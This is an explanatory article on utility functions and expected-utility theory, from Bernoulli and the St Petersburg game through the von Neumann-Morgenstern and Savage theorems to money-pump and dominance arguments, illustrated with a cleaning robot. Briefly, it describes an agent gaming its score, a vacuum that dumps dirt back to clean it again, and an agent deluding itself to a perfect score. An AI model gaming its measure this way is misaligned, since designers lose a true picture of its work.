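# Utility functions as measures of success for artificial agents

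## What is a utility function?

A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome of a decision, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists use utility functions to describe what people prefer and to predict what they will choose. Designers of artificial agents use them to specify what a machine should bring about, so that it can compare its options even when their outcomes are uncertain. The idea goes back to eighteenth-century mathematicians who studied games of chance. The word "utility" has changed meaning more than once since then, and the older meanings still affect how people understand it.

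### Agents, outcomes and lotteries

In the *Intelligent Agents* chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, such as wheels or a display screen. Their simplest example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. At each step, the machine receives a percept, which is its location and whether there is dirt there. It then moves left or right, sucks up dirt, or does nothing. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action, given what has happened so far. "If this square is dirty, suck; otherwise go to the other square" is a complete policy for this machine.

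An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent or its designer cares about. The description has to be complete because preferences can depend on circumstances. The philosopher Daniel Hausman writes in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that he has no preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer" in general, but he has one at seven in the morning with cereal and a different one on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. A preference ranks outcomes described in that much detail, and the agent either puts one above the other or is indifferent between them.

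Most actions could have more than one outcome, so decision theorists treat an action as a lottery, which is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Hausman imagines Amy, who meets a lost dog and wonders whether to approach it. She thinks that if she does, there is a probability of 0.6 that she will get it back to its owner, 0.3 that it will run away, and 0.1 that it will bite her and then run away. To decide what to do, she also needs to know how much she minds a bite compared with how much she wants the dog home.

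A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how desirable it is. Suppose Amy assigns 10 to returning the dog, −50 to being bitten, and 0 to both the dog's escape and walking past. If she approaches, the probabilities of a return, a bite and an escape are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The expected utility of approaching is the average of the utilities, weighted by these probabilities: 0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) + 0.3 × 0 = 1. This is higher than the 0 for walking past, so she should approach. If she assigns −100 to a bite instead, the expected utility falls to −4 and she should walk past, even though the probabilities are the same.

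### The St Petersburg game

The first theorists of probability did this calculation with money. They multiplied each possible gain by its probability, added up the products, and valued the gamble at the total, called its expected value. Daniel Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738), objected that this rule values a gamble the same for everyone, even though people's circumstances differ. He described a very poor man who has a lottery ticket that pays either nothing or 20,000 ducats with equal probability, so its expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the poor man would not be foolish to sell the ticket for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy it at that price.

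Daniel Bernoulli's most famous example came from his cousin Nicolaus, who had posed an early version, played with a die, to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort in 1713. In the version Daniel published, Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if heads comes on the first toss, two if it comes on the second, four if it comes on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The problem is to work out how much the game is worth to Paul.

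Each possible ending adds half a ducat to the game's expected value in money. The first adds ½ × 1, the second ¼ × 2, the third ⅛ × 4, and so on. The number of throws has no limit, so the sum ½ + ½ + ½ + … grows without limit, and the old rule implies that Paul should pay any finite price to play once. Nicolaus remarked that any reasonable man would gladly sell his place in the game for twenty ducats.

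Nearly all of the game's expected value comes from prizes that the player will almost certainly never win. A player who pays twenty ducats to play comes out ahead only if the first five throws are all tails, which happens one time in 32. The expected value reaches twenty ducats only when the sum includes every possible ending up to the fortieth throw, and a game that ends on that throw pays about 550 billion ducats but has a probability of about one in 1.1 trillion.

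Bernoulli still averaged over outcomes, but he averaged their utility instead of their monetary value. He proposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has, so a gain dx to someone with wealth x adds b·dx/x, where b is a constant. Adding up these increments from a starting wealth a to wealth x gives a utility of b·log(x/a). Each doubling of wealth adds the same utility, so each extra ducat adds less as wealth grows, which economists now call diminishing marginal utility.

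The table works out both averages for a player with no other wealth, with utility as the base-2 logarithm of the prize.

| First heads on throw | Probability | Prize in ducats | Probability × prize | Utility of prize | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 8 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.1875 |
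| 5 | 1/32 | 16 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 32 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.078 |
| All throws | 1 | | no limit | | 1 |

The expected utility is 1, which is the utility of two ducats, so the game is worth two ducats to this player. Bernoulli reached the same figure and then varied the player's wealth. He found that the game should be worth about three ducats to a player who has ten, about four to one who has a hundred, and about six to one who has a thousand. The figures for players with some wealth are the realistic ones, because Bernoulli counted the capacity to earn as wealth, so even a beggar has some.

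By the same formula, the lottery ticket is worth about 1,318 ducats to a man with 100 ducats and about 9,950 to a man with a million. The formula also explains why insurance can benefit both parties. In Bernoulli's example, a Petersburg merchant ships a cargo worth 10,000 rubles on a route where five ships in a hundred sink, and an insurer charges 800 rubles to cover it. The average loss is only 500 rubles, but the merchant should still pay if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and the insurer should accept if he has more than about 14,243.

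The Geneva mathematician Gabriel Cramer had this idea before Bernoulli. He wrote to Nicolaus in 1728 that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. When he treated every sum above 2²⁴ ducats (about 17 million) as no better than that sum, he got a value of 13 ducats for the game. He got a little under three with utility as the square root of money.

Neither Bernoulli's curve nor Cramer's fully solves the problem. The mathematician Karl Menger observed in 1934 that larger prizes bring it back, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. Suppose the prizes are 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 ducats, squaring at each step. Their base-2 logarithms are 2, 4, 8 and 16, so each throw again adds the same amount to the total, which is now expected utility. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that a rational agent's utility function should have an upper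 bound, which Cramer's cap provides but Bernoulli's logarithm does not.

### From pleasure to preference

Bernoulli gave a formula for utility but did not settle what the number measures. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham tied the word to feeling, defining utility as an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness, which he treated as the same thing, or to prevent their opposites. On this view, something is in a person's interest when it increases his total pleasure or reduces his total pain. In a later note, Bentham complained that "utility" does not point to pleasure and pain as clearly as "happiness" does, and that this had kept some readers from accepting his principle.

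If utility is an amount of pleasure, it should be measurable. The economist Francis Edgeworth believed it could be measured directly and looked to advances in "physio-psychology" for the means (Colander 2007, *Retrospectives*). In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), he imagined a "hedonimeter", an instrument that would register a person's pleasure from moment to moment.

Economists then found that much of their work did not require amounts of utility. To predict which basket of goods a shopper will buy when there is no uncertainty, they need only know how the shopper ranks the baskets. Vilfredo Pareto built his theory of choice on rankings in 1906, and John Hicks and Roy Allen completed the programme in the 1930s. Hausman pictures such a ranking as a list on lined paper, with preferred items on higher rows and equally good ones on the same row. Any numbers that rise with the rows can serve as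 utilities, and economists call utility in this sense ordinal. If Jill ranks bread above bananas and bananas above apples, then 3, 2 and 1 describe her preferences, and so do 10, 2 and 1.

Ordinal utilities are not enough to compare lotteries. Suppose Jill can have either a banana for certain or a coin toss between bread and an apple. The toss averages 2 under the first set of numbers, which makes it as good as the banana, but 5.5 under the second, which makes it far better. Both sets describe the same ranking of foods, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which option Jill would or should choose.

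John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern closed this gap in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They started from a person's preferences among lotteries as well as sure things. They proved that if those preferences are consistent in certain ways, one can assign a number to each outcome so that the probability-weighted averages rank the lotteries as the person does. Utility again had a meaningful scale, as it had for Edgeworth, but now the scale came from choices under risk. If Jill is indifferent between the banana and the coin toss, her utility for the banana is halfway between her utilities for the coin toss's two outcomes, regardless of how much she enjoys eating it.

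### A quantity felt or a preference described

The word "utility" therefore has two quite different meanings. Felt utility is a quantity that occurs in the agent, like warmth, and that an instrument might in principle measure. Representational utility is a description of what the agent prefers, not something the agent contains or consumes. Hausman warns against the natural mistake of saying that Jill picked the banana over the apple because it has more utility. This gets the explanation backwards, since she prefers the banana, for whatever reason, and the higher number records that preference. The mathematics is the same whether a person who maximises utility in this sense cares about pleasure, her children, or the fate of a forest she will never visit.

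The difference matters in practice when an agent can affect its own readings. Suppose a woman wants her brother to be safe. If her utility is a feeling of relief, both a rescue and a comforting lie raise it. If her utility function describes a preference for outcomes in which he is safe, the lie does not improve the outcome, and she can rank "he is in danger and I feel fine" below "he is safe and I am worried". *Utility versus Reward function*, an essay on artificial agents, similarly distinguishes reward, a number the agent receives at each step, from utility, which the agent never "receives", though it can make high-utility states of the world more or less probable.

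Choices are evidence of preferences only when combined with assumptions about what the chooser believes. Revealed preference theory, which still has followers, instead defines preferences as choices. Paul Samuelson proposed this approach in 1938, hoping to rid economics of unobservable mental states. Hausman rejects it with the end of *Romeo and Juliet*. Romeo takes poison because he falsely believes Juliet is dead, when she is only asleep and he could still elope with her. If choice defined preference, he would have preferred death to eloping, which he plainly did not. Hausman's account concerns people, and he allows that the preferences of groups, animals or machines may call for different claims. But his point about belief also applies to a machine with a faulty sensor. An observer who ignores the fault will misread what the machine is built to achieve.

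### The designer's score and the agent's own

In the first edition of *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (1995) called the criteria that determine how successful an agent is a "performance measure". The designer chooses this measure and applies it from outside the agent. In the later edition, they insist that it should score the states of the environment and not the states of the agent. An agent judged by its own opinion of its performance could achieve a perfect score by deluding itself.

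A measure based on the environment can still reward the wrong behaviour. If the designer scores the vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift, the best policy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt back on it, and clean again. Russell and Norvig advise designers to score what they want in the environment, here a clean floor, instead of the behaviour they expect to produce it. The measure could instead give one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps. The designer would still have to decide whether a machine that does a mediocre job all day deserves the same score as one that works hard and takes long breaks, since both can achieve the same average cleanliness.

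If clean squares stay clean, the simple policy given earlier (suck if dirty, otherwise go to the other square) does as well as any policy could under the clean-square measure. If the measure also subtracts one point per move, the policy does badly, because it keeps moving between the two squares after both are clean. It then scores about one point per step, while a machine that stopped would score two. The program is the same in both cases, so whether it is rational depends on the measure, which is not part of its code.

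A utility function, by contrast, is part of the agent. *Intelligent Agents* calls it "essentially an internalization of the performance measure". The agent has its own scoring rule, predicts what each action would lead to, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. This takes far more computation than following a fixed rule. The vacuum cleaner does not need a utility function, but a taxi does, because a bare goal such as "reach the airport" only divides outcomes into successes and failures and cannot rank a fast, frightening ride against a slow, safe one. A utility function sets how much risk a gain in speed is worth. When no route is certain to succeed, it also lets the taxi weigh the chance of success against the importance of what it might achieve.

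Russell and Norvig say that an agent that maximises its internal function behaves rationally by the designer's performance measure only if the two agree. This agreement may be hard to arrange. According to online notes to the newest edition, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, the performance measure may itself be unknown, because the designer is unsure how to write it down or does not know whose preferences the machine will serve. An agent that learns also needs a standard of success to give it feedback on how well it is doing. In *Intelligent Agents* that standard is fixed, and Russell and Norvig ask the reader to think of it as lying outside the agent altogether, because the agent must not change it to fit its own behaviour.

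## How are preferences turned into numbers?

A designer who wants to give a machine a utility function needs numbers, but she usually starts with only a ranking. Suppose she is building a cleaning robot for a two-room flat, and she ranks the outcomes from best to worst as "all clean", "one room clean", "nothing done" and "vase broken". The robot has a careful programme, which is certain to clean one room, and a fast one, which cleans both rooms with probability 0.85 and otherwise breaks a vase. Her ranking does not settle which programme the robot should run. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies the further preferences she needs, and its proof shows how to turn them into numbers.

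### The four axioms

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, and a sure outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. The notation A ≿ B means the designer finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B means she finds A strictly better, and A ~ B means she is indifferent. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

A and C may themselves be lotteries, in which case the probabilities multiply. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between the fast programme and staying in its dock, it produces "all clean" with probability 0.425, "vase broken" with 0.075 and "nothing done" with 0.5. The theory assumes that the designer cares only about these final probabilities and not about how many stages lead to them.

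| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For all A and B: A ≿ B or B ≿ A | She can compare any two lotteries |
| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C | Her comparisons form a single order |
| Independence | For all C and 0 < p ≤ 1: A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C | Mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better |
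| Continuity | If A ≿ B ≿ C, there is a p from 0 to 1 such that pA + (1 − p)C ~ B | Some gamble between a better lottery and a worse one is exactly as good as one in between |

Completeness and transitivity are enough to rank a finite list of outcomes, and so to give ordinal utilities. The other two axioms, independence and continuity, govern her attitude to risk. If she prefers the fast programme to the careful one, independence means she still prefers it when a power cut might stop the robot before it starts, because the power cut is equally likely and equally bad either way. Continuity means she will accept a small enough chance of a broken vase to get both rooms clean instead of one. Whether a rational agent has to obey these axioms is a separate dispute.

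Small changes in wording can make the theorem false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states independence in one direction only: if A is at least as good as B, then A mixed with C is at least as good as B mixed with C. A designer might face just two outcomes, "all clean" and "vase broken", and think any risk of breakage is as bad as certain breakage. She satisfies this version and the other axioms, but no utility function describes her preferences, because an even chance of the two outcomes would need a utility halfway between theirs and also equal to the lower one. The version of independence in the table excludes her preferences because it uses "if and only if".

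*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) also rules her out, in a version of the theorem written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. But Li's continuity axiom is too strong. Whenever A ≿ B ≿ C and A ≻ C, it requires some mixture of A and C to be strictly better than B. Independence makes that impossible when B is A itself, so the axiom should apply only when B lies strictly between the other two. A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its axioms, but people still have to make sure that the axioms are the right ones.

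### From gambles to a scale

A representation theorem proves that one can describe any preferences that obey certain axioms as maximising some utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's covers a finite set of outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and all the lotteries over them. Preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that

A ≿ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B), where EU(A) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

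and p₁, …, pₙ are the probabilities of the outcomes under A.

The proof builds u from the designer's choices. She sets the best outcome, "all clean", at 1 and the worst, "vase broken", at 0. To place "one room clean", she compares getting it for certain with a gamble that gives "all clean" with probability p and "vase broken" otherwise. At p = 0.5 she prefers the certain outcome, and at p = 0.95 she prefers the gamble. Continuity guarantees a probability at which she is indifferent, and she finds it at 0.8 by trying values in between. So u(one room clean) = 0.8, and the same procedure gives 0.6 for "nothing done".

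Independence guarantees that there is only one such probability for each outcome. A gamble with a 0.9 chance of "all clean" and one with a 0.8 chance both include a 0.8 chance of "all clean" and a 0.1 chance of breakage. They differ only in the remaining 0.1, where the first gives "all clean" and the second gives breakage. By independence, she must therefore prefer the first gamble, so she cannot be indifferent between "one room clean" and both gambles.

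The numbers found from simple gambles can also be used to score complicated ones. Suppose a third programme leaves one room clean with probability 0.5, nothing done with probability 0.3 and the vase broken with probability 0.2. By independence, she can replace "one room clean" with the gamble she finds equally good, which has a 0.8 chance of "all clean" and otherwise gives "vase broken". She can replace "nothing done" in the same way, with a gamble that has a 0.6 chance of "all clean". The only possible outcomes are now "all clean" and "vase broken", and the total probability of "all clean" is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.58, which is also the programme's expected utility.

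Under the four axioms, any lottery reduces to a gamble between the best outcome and the worst, and the designer prefers whichever lottery gives the higher chance of the best. Bernoulli assumed that people should average utilities, but here the averaging follows from the axioms. Suppose the best outcome scores 1 and the worst scores 0. A robot's fast programme has an 85% chance of the best outcome and a 15% chance of the worst, so it scores 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85. The careful programme scores 0.8, and a third programme scores slightly less than leaving the robot in its dock, which scores 0.6. The robot should therefore run the fast programme. The four axioms apply to whole outcomes, and a designer who wants to add up rewards step by step needs a fifth.

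### What the numbers fix and what they leave open

The designer chose 1 and 0 arbitrarily for the two ends of the scale. The table shows the effects of two changes to the numbers, both of which keep the outcomes in the same order.

| | u | 10u + 5 | √u |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| One room clean | 0.8 | 13 | 0.894 |
| Nothing done | 0.6 | 11 | 0.775 |
| Vase broken | 0 | 5 | 0 |
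| Expected utility of fast programme | 0.85 | 13.5 | 0.85 |
| Expected utility of careful programme | 0.8 | 13 | 0.894 |
| Better programme | Fast | Fast | Careful |

Multiplying by 10 and adding 5 does the same to every expected utility, so the choice stays the same. Taking square roots reverses it. Mathematicians call a change of the form v = a·u + b, with a greater than zero, a positive affine transformation, and no other kind of change preserves all her preferences. To see why, suppose that v also represents them. She is indifferent between an outcome x and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability u(x) and the worst otherwise, so v must assign both the same value:

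v(x) = u(x)·v(best) + (1 − u(x))·v(worst) = [v(best) − v(worst)]·u(x) + v(worst)

This is u multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Once she has chosen numbers for the best and worst outcomes, her preferences determine the numbers for all the others.

The ratio between two differences in utility is the same on every permitted scale. The step from "one room clean" to "all clean" is 0.2 and the step from "vase broken" to "one room clean" is 0.8, a ratio of 1 to 4. On the second scale the steps are 2 and 8, which gives the same ratio. The designer would be indifferent between the gamble and one clean room if the odds of breakage matched this ratio, with one breakage to four successes, or a 20% risk. Under the square roots, the ratio is about 1 to 8.5 and she would tolerate a risk of only 10.6%, which is less than the fast programme's 15%. Taking square roots therefore changes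 the preferences being described, making the designer more cautious.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* compares utility with other kinds of measurement. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which can scratch which, and only the order of its numbers is meaningful. Ratios of lengths are meaningful too, since a plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. Utility falls between the two, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. It has no natural zero, so its ratios depend on the scale, and "all clean" has 1.67 times the utility of "nothing done" on the first scale but 1.36 times on the second. A negative utility also doesn't show that an outcome is bad in itself. If the designer sets "nothing done" at 0 by subtracting 0.6 from every utility, "vase broken" becomes −0.6 and all her choices stay the same.

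The numbers also have no common unit across people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two travellers who rank Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff in the same order and accept the same gambles between them. One may be thrilled to go to Cardiff while the other considers it only the least bad option, but their preferences would not show this difference.

This causes a problem when a robot serves two people. Suppose the designer has a flatmate who agrees with her except that he places "one room clean" at 0.95. The fast programme is better by 0.05 for her and worse by 0.10 for him, so the sum of their utilities is higher for the careful programme. If she multiplies all her utilities by 10, they represent her preferences just as well, but the sum is then 0.4 higher for the fast programme. Anyone who wants to add up different people's utilities therefore needs a further reason for choosing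 their scales.

### When nobody supplies the probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, but a designer rarely knows that a programme will break a vase exactly 15% of the time, so she has to rely on her own beliefs. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already shown, in *Truth and Probability* (1926), how a person's preferences could reveal both her beliefs and her utilities. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, his idea was an answer to the economists who had settled for ordinal utility, and von Neumann later rediscovered it and published a simpler version.

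A person's choice between bets depends on how likely she thinks an event is and how much she wants the prizes. To separate these influences, Ramsey first looked for an event that she considers exactly as likely as not. Suppose the designer doesn't care how a coin lands, apart from any prizes that depend on it. Ramsey would call the proposition that it lands heads "ethically neutral". One bet gives "all clean" on heads and "nothing done" on tails, and another reverses the prizes. If the designer prefers "all clean" to "nothing done" but is indifferent between the bets, she must think heads and tails equally likely.

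She can now use the coin to measure utilities. If she is indifferent between a toss for A or D and a toss for B or C, then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so the step from B up to A is as large as the step from D up to C. By finding more steps of equal size, she can build a whole scale.

The designer can use these utilities to measure her other beliefs. Suppose the fast programme breaks the vase only if the vase is near the edge of its shelf, and she is indifferent between running this programme and the outcome "all clean except the hall", which she has already given a utility of 0.85. Her probability p that the vase is safely back from the edge must then satisfy p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = 0.85, so p = 0.85.

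Ramsey only sketched his theorem, saying that filling in the details would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two" (quoted in Bradley 2004, *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*). Bradley thinks the gaps led people to neglect features of Ramsey's work that surpass later decision theory. Philosophers have also questioned the idea of ethically neutral propositions, and Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a theorem that doesn't use them.

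The statistician Leonard Savage gave a full proof, from different axioms, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He described an act by the outcome it would have in each possible state of the world. In his example, breaking a sixth egg into an omelette gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten. He defined thinking one event more likely than another as preferring to stake a prize on it. One of his six axioms requires that the size of the prize not affect which event a person bets on. Another in effect requires events of arbitrarily small probability, which repeated coin tosses can provide.

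Coin tosses can also be used to turn comparisons into probabilities. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely sequences. Suppose the designer would rather bet that the vase is near the edge than that the tosses will produce one of 153 listed sequences, but her preference reverses when the list has 154. Her probability that the vase is near the edge is then between 153/1,024 and 154/1,024, or about 0.1494 and 0.1504. More tosses would narrow the range.

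Savage proved that preferences satisfying his axioms fit exactly one probability function P, along with a utility function that is unique up to positive affine transformation. He obtained the utilities by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method once he had the probabilities. The agent ranks each act f by

U(f) = P(s₁)·u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)·u(f(s₂)) + …

where f(s) is the outcome of f in state s.

This result depends on preferences over a vast range of imaginary acts. Savage counted every possible assignment of outcomes to states as an act, including those that give the same outcome in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether any act could bring everyone total bliss even in a state where a meteor wipes out the human race.

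The states must also be independent of the acts. "The vase falls" is not a suitable state for the robot's designer, because the fast programme makes a fall more likely. "The vase is near the edge" is suitable if neither programme moves the vase beforehand. But to choose suitable states, she must already have beliefs about what depends on what, and Savage wanted to work out her beliefs from her preferences.

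Richard Jeffrey's theory, published in 1965, avoids both problems. He assigned both probabilities and utilities to propositions, including propositions about what the agent does, and weighted each result by its probability given the act. The drawback is that preferences no longer determine a single probability function. Two functions can fit the same preferences equally well but differ in which of two events has the higher probability.

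### A summary of choices or a strength of desire?

The theorems don't settle what the designer's 0.8 describes. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, separates two questions. One is whether preferences define utility or only help an observer discover it. The other is whether utility corresponds to anything psychologically real, such as strength of desire. Formalists think it does not, and they treat 0.8 as shorthand for the gambles the designer would accept. Some realists think that desires have strengths of their own and that choices are only evidence of those strengths. Functionalists take a middle position and think that utility is a real state of the agent, defined partly by its role in forming preferences.

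The answer affects what the advice to maximise expected utility means. Formalists take it to mean only that people's preferences should obey the axioms, while realists think those preferences should also fit what people actually believe and desire.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's remarks suit the formalist. They acknowledged that they had practically defined utility as the quantity it is legitimate to average, and that their axioms left no room for a separate liking or dislike of gambling. The designer's 0.8 might therefore mean that one clean room nearly satisfies her, or that it satisfies her much less but she hates taking risks. The theorem assigns the same number to both attitudes if they lead to the same choices. Ramsey also moved away from psychology in his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, where he stopped treating subjective probability as a psychological quantity and took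 it to be a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility.

Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue against reading these numbers as facts about the mind. We can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, they point out, but that does not make it one. Suppose Sherlock Holmes's preferences satisfy the axioms, and his beliefs and desires then change to Moriarty's while his preferences stay the same. The theorem still assigns him the old probabilities and utilities, although these no longer describe what he believes and wants.

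The same problem arises for two versions of the cleaning robot. One stores the utilities 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0 and averages them, while the other stores their square roots and squares each number before averaging. The robots always make the same choices, so an observer who sees only those choices cannot tell which numbers a robot stores. Meacham and Weisberg transform degrees of belief in a similar way, using the function 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns a probability of 0.85 into about 4.67 and one of 0.15 into about −0.82. An agent with these unusual degrees of belief and a decision rule adjusted to suit them has the same preferences as an ordinary maximiser of expected utility.

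People often fail to maximise expected utility, which counts against the claim that the theorem's numbers match their real beliefs and desires. For example, many will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. Meacham and Weisberg also reject the weaker claim that the match is approximate, because rival psychological theories fit human choices better and a rough match is not the precise measure the theorem seemed to offer. There is no evidence that the numbers match even for people who obey the axioms, because nobody has observed such people.

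Defining "utility" instead as whatever number the theorem assigns would make it pointless to advise anyone to maximise expected utility. People who violate the axioms would have no utilities, and everyone else would maximise expected utility by definition. Requiring only that people act as if they maximised expected utility is also not enough. Meacham and Weisberg imagine Jones, who wants nothing more than to drink the malt whisky in front of him but pours it down the sink. Under this requirement, he has done nothing irrational as long as his choices could be those of a puritan who maximises expected utility.

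The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies and a difficulty for each. Those who accept the definition have to show that expected utility explains behaviour better than the alternatives. Others could offer probabilities and utilities as precise replacements for the everyday notions of belief and desire, but Meacham and Weisberg think them poor replacements because they don't apply to most people. Facts about the agent other than its preferences might also single out one representation, but someone would have to say which facts.

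The philosopher David Christensen tries to close the gap for beliefs by proposing that rationality requires anyone more confident of one event than another to prefer staking a prize on the first. Meacham and Weisberg reply that their strange function meets this requirement because it keeps beliefs in the same order. The philosopher Lyle Zynda proposes that only the order is real. Meacham and Weisberg object that this discards too much. An ordering alone cannot explain why it takes no thought to choose between betting on 2 + 2 = 4 and betting that George W. Bush is an alien, but some thought to choose between betting that Bush is an alien and betting that Dick Cheney is.

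These objections are strong against inferring an agent's desires from its choices, but much weaker against the designer's use of the theorem, because she needs a score for her robot, not a theory of her own mind. Meacham and Weisberg are right that, on an "as if" reading, the theorem adds no justification beyond that of the axioms, but it still saves her a lot of work. After she had ranked the four outcomes, two comparisons gave her utilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and with these the robot can calculate which of any two lotteries over the outcomes she would prefer.

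## Why should success be scored by expected utility?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that a designer who accepts the four axioms must rank her robot's programmes by expected utility. To give her a reason to accept the axioms, decision theorists have tried to show that agents who break them will, in some situations, lose something they want through their own choices. Some writers on AI safety go further and predict that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility, whatever their designers intended, because systems that waste what they value will lose out to systems that don't. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) traces this prediction to Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI.

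### Paying to go round in a circle

The best-known argument concerns circular preferences, which violate transitivity. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells a 1955 example in which a dean shows a new recruit three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. When two salaries are close, the recruit wants the more prestigious job, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But the difference in pay between A and C outweighs the prestige, so she prefers C to A.

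She starts with A. The dean lets her exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and charges $20 each time. She accepts every offer because she values each new contract at over $20 more than the one she gives up. She ends up with the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades. Philosophers call someone in her position a money pump.

A recruit who knows all the offers in advance can avoid this. She can see that if she took B, she would then buy back A, at a total cost of $60. She would rather keep C, so she stops after the first trade, having paid $20 for a contract she prefers to A, which is not a loss.

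*Money-Pump Arguments* therefore includes a scheme that works on people who look ahead. The dean now makes up to three offers and ends the meeting as soon as the recruit accepts one. She first offers to let the recruit keep A for $20, then to swap A for B for free, and finally to swap A for C for free. If the recruit refuses all three, she keeps A and pays nothing. But she would accept the third offer, since she prefers C to A. Her choice at the second offer is therefore between B and C, and she would take B. Her choice at the first is then between B and A less $20, so she pays the $20. Gustafsson extends the scheme until the recruit pays more than $1,000,000 for a contract she could have kept for nothing.

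The reasoning assumes that at each offer she considers only the options still open to her. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability, and his arguments for completeness and independence depend on it too. She might try to escape the argument by caring about what she passed up, and rank "A less $20, when I could have had A free" below B. Gustafsson replies that a lost opportunity is a sunk cost, and that if any such detail could distinguish two outcomes, no sequence of choices would violate an axiom.

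### Averages in the long run

An older argument relies on repetition. By the law of large numbers, an agent that faces the same gamble many times, independently, will almost certainly average close to the gamble's expected value. The robot's fast programme has an expected utility of 0.85, while the careful one always scores 0.8. The chance that the fast programme averages less than 0.8 is below one in 50,000 over 1,000 evenings, but about 18% over ten. On a single evening the fast programme scores either 1 or 0, so a designer who will run it only once may wonder why the average should matter to her.

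An agent could treat all the different gambles it will ever face as one long series. The law of large numbers applies to such a series if the gambles are independent and none is big enough to outweigh the rest. But the choices that most need a theory are often the big ones, such as a gamble that could end the series.

Repetition can also be a reason not to maximize the average. Suppose a gambler may stake any share of her money on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and a win pays her as much as she staked. Staking everything on heads gives her the highest expected wealth at each toss, and after 20 tosses her expected wealth is 38 times what she began with. Yet the chance that she has any money left is about one in 27,000, because a single tail loses everything. The law of large numbers does not help her, since her results multiply instead of adding up. The robot's designer also has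 to assume that results add up. If the hundredth broken vase would upset her more than the first, the value of 1,000 evenings is not the sum of their separate utilities.

### What Wald's theorem takes for granted

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald found an argument, based on dominance, that works for a single choice. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Suppose there is a spill in either the kitchen or the hall, and the robot has time to clean only one.

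| Option | Utility if the spill is in the kitchen | Utility if the spill is in the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen | 2 | −1 |
| Clean the hall | −1 | 2 |
| Stay in the dock | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin between kitchen and hall | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the robot cannot toss coins, nothing dominates staying in the dock, since cleaning either room is worse than staying in one state. But staying is never the best option by expected utility. If the probability of a kitchen spill is p, cleaning the kitchen scores 3p − 1 and cleaning the hall scores 2 − 3p, and at least one of these is always 0.5 or more. If the robot can toss a coin to choose which room to clean, dominance also rules out staying, because the coin toss dominates it.

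Wald's complete class theorem generalises this result. With finitely many states and options, and with random mixtures allowed, the undominated options are exactly those that maximise expected utility for some set of state probabilities that are all above zero. When there are two states, a graph can show each option as a point whose coordinates are its utilities in those states. Random mixtures fill in the lines between the points, so the options form a solid shape without dents. An undominated option lies on the upper right edge, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the ratio between the two probabilities. The same reasoning applies to policies that respond to observations.

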